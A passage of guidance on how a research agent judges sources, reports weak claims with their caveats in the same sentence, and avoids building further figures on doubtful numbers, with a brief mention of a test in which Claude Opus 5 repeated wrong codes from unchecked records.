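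A primary source is also a poor choice when its author has something to gain. A company's press release is the best source for what the company announced, but weak evidence that its product works. A paper that reports a scientific finding is the primary source for what the researchers measured. A good review of 20 such studies is usually a better guide to whether the finding holds, because the reviewers compared results the original researchers may not have known.

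Often an agent finds only weak sources. It should look for any record they drew on, and search with wording that could bring up a different answer. If it still finds nothing better, it can report the claim, but it should say in the same sentence what the source is and why it is weak: "A travel blog puts the number of passengers in 2024 at 412,000, but gives no source, and neither the operator nor the port authority appears to publish a count." This is more useful than leaving the claim out or giving only the number and a link.

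The agent should also avoid basing other claims on the number. If it uses the blog's figure to calculate growth since 2023, the percentage will look like a new finding, and the doubt about its origin will be easy to miss. A warning in the agent's notes may not be enough, because Claude Opus 5 repeated wrong codes from records marked "unchecked" in Bronder's test. It would be safer for the software to withhold such claims from the step that writes the conclusions. If the user's question depends entirely on the passenger count, the agent should say that it found no reliable figure.
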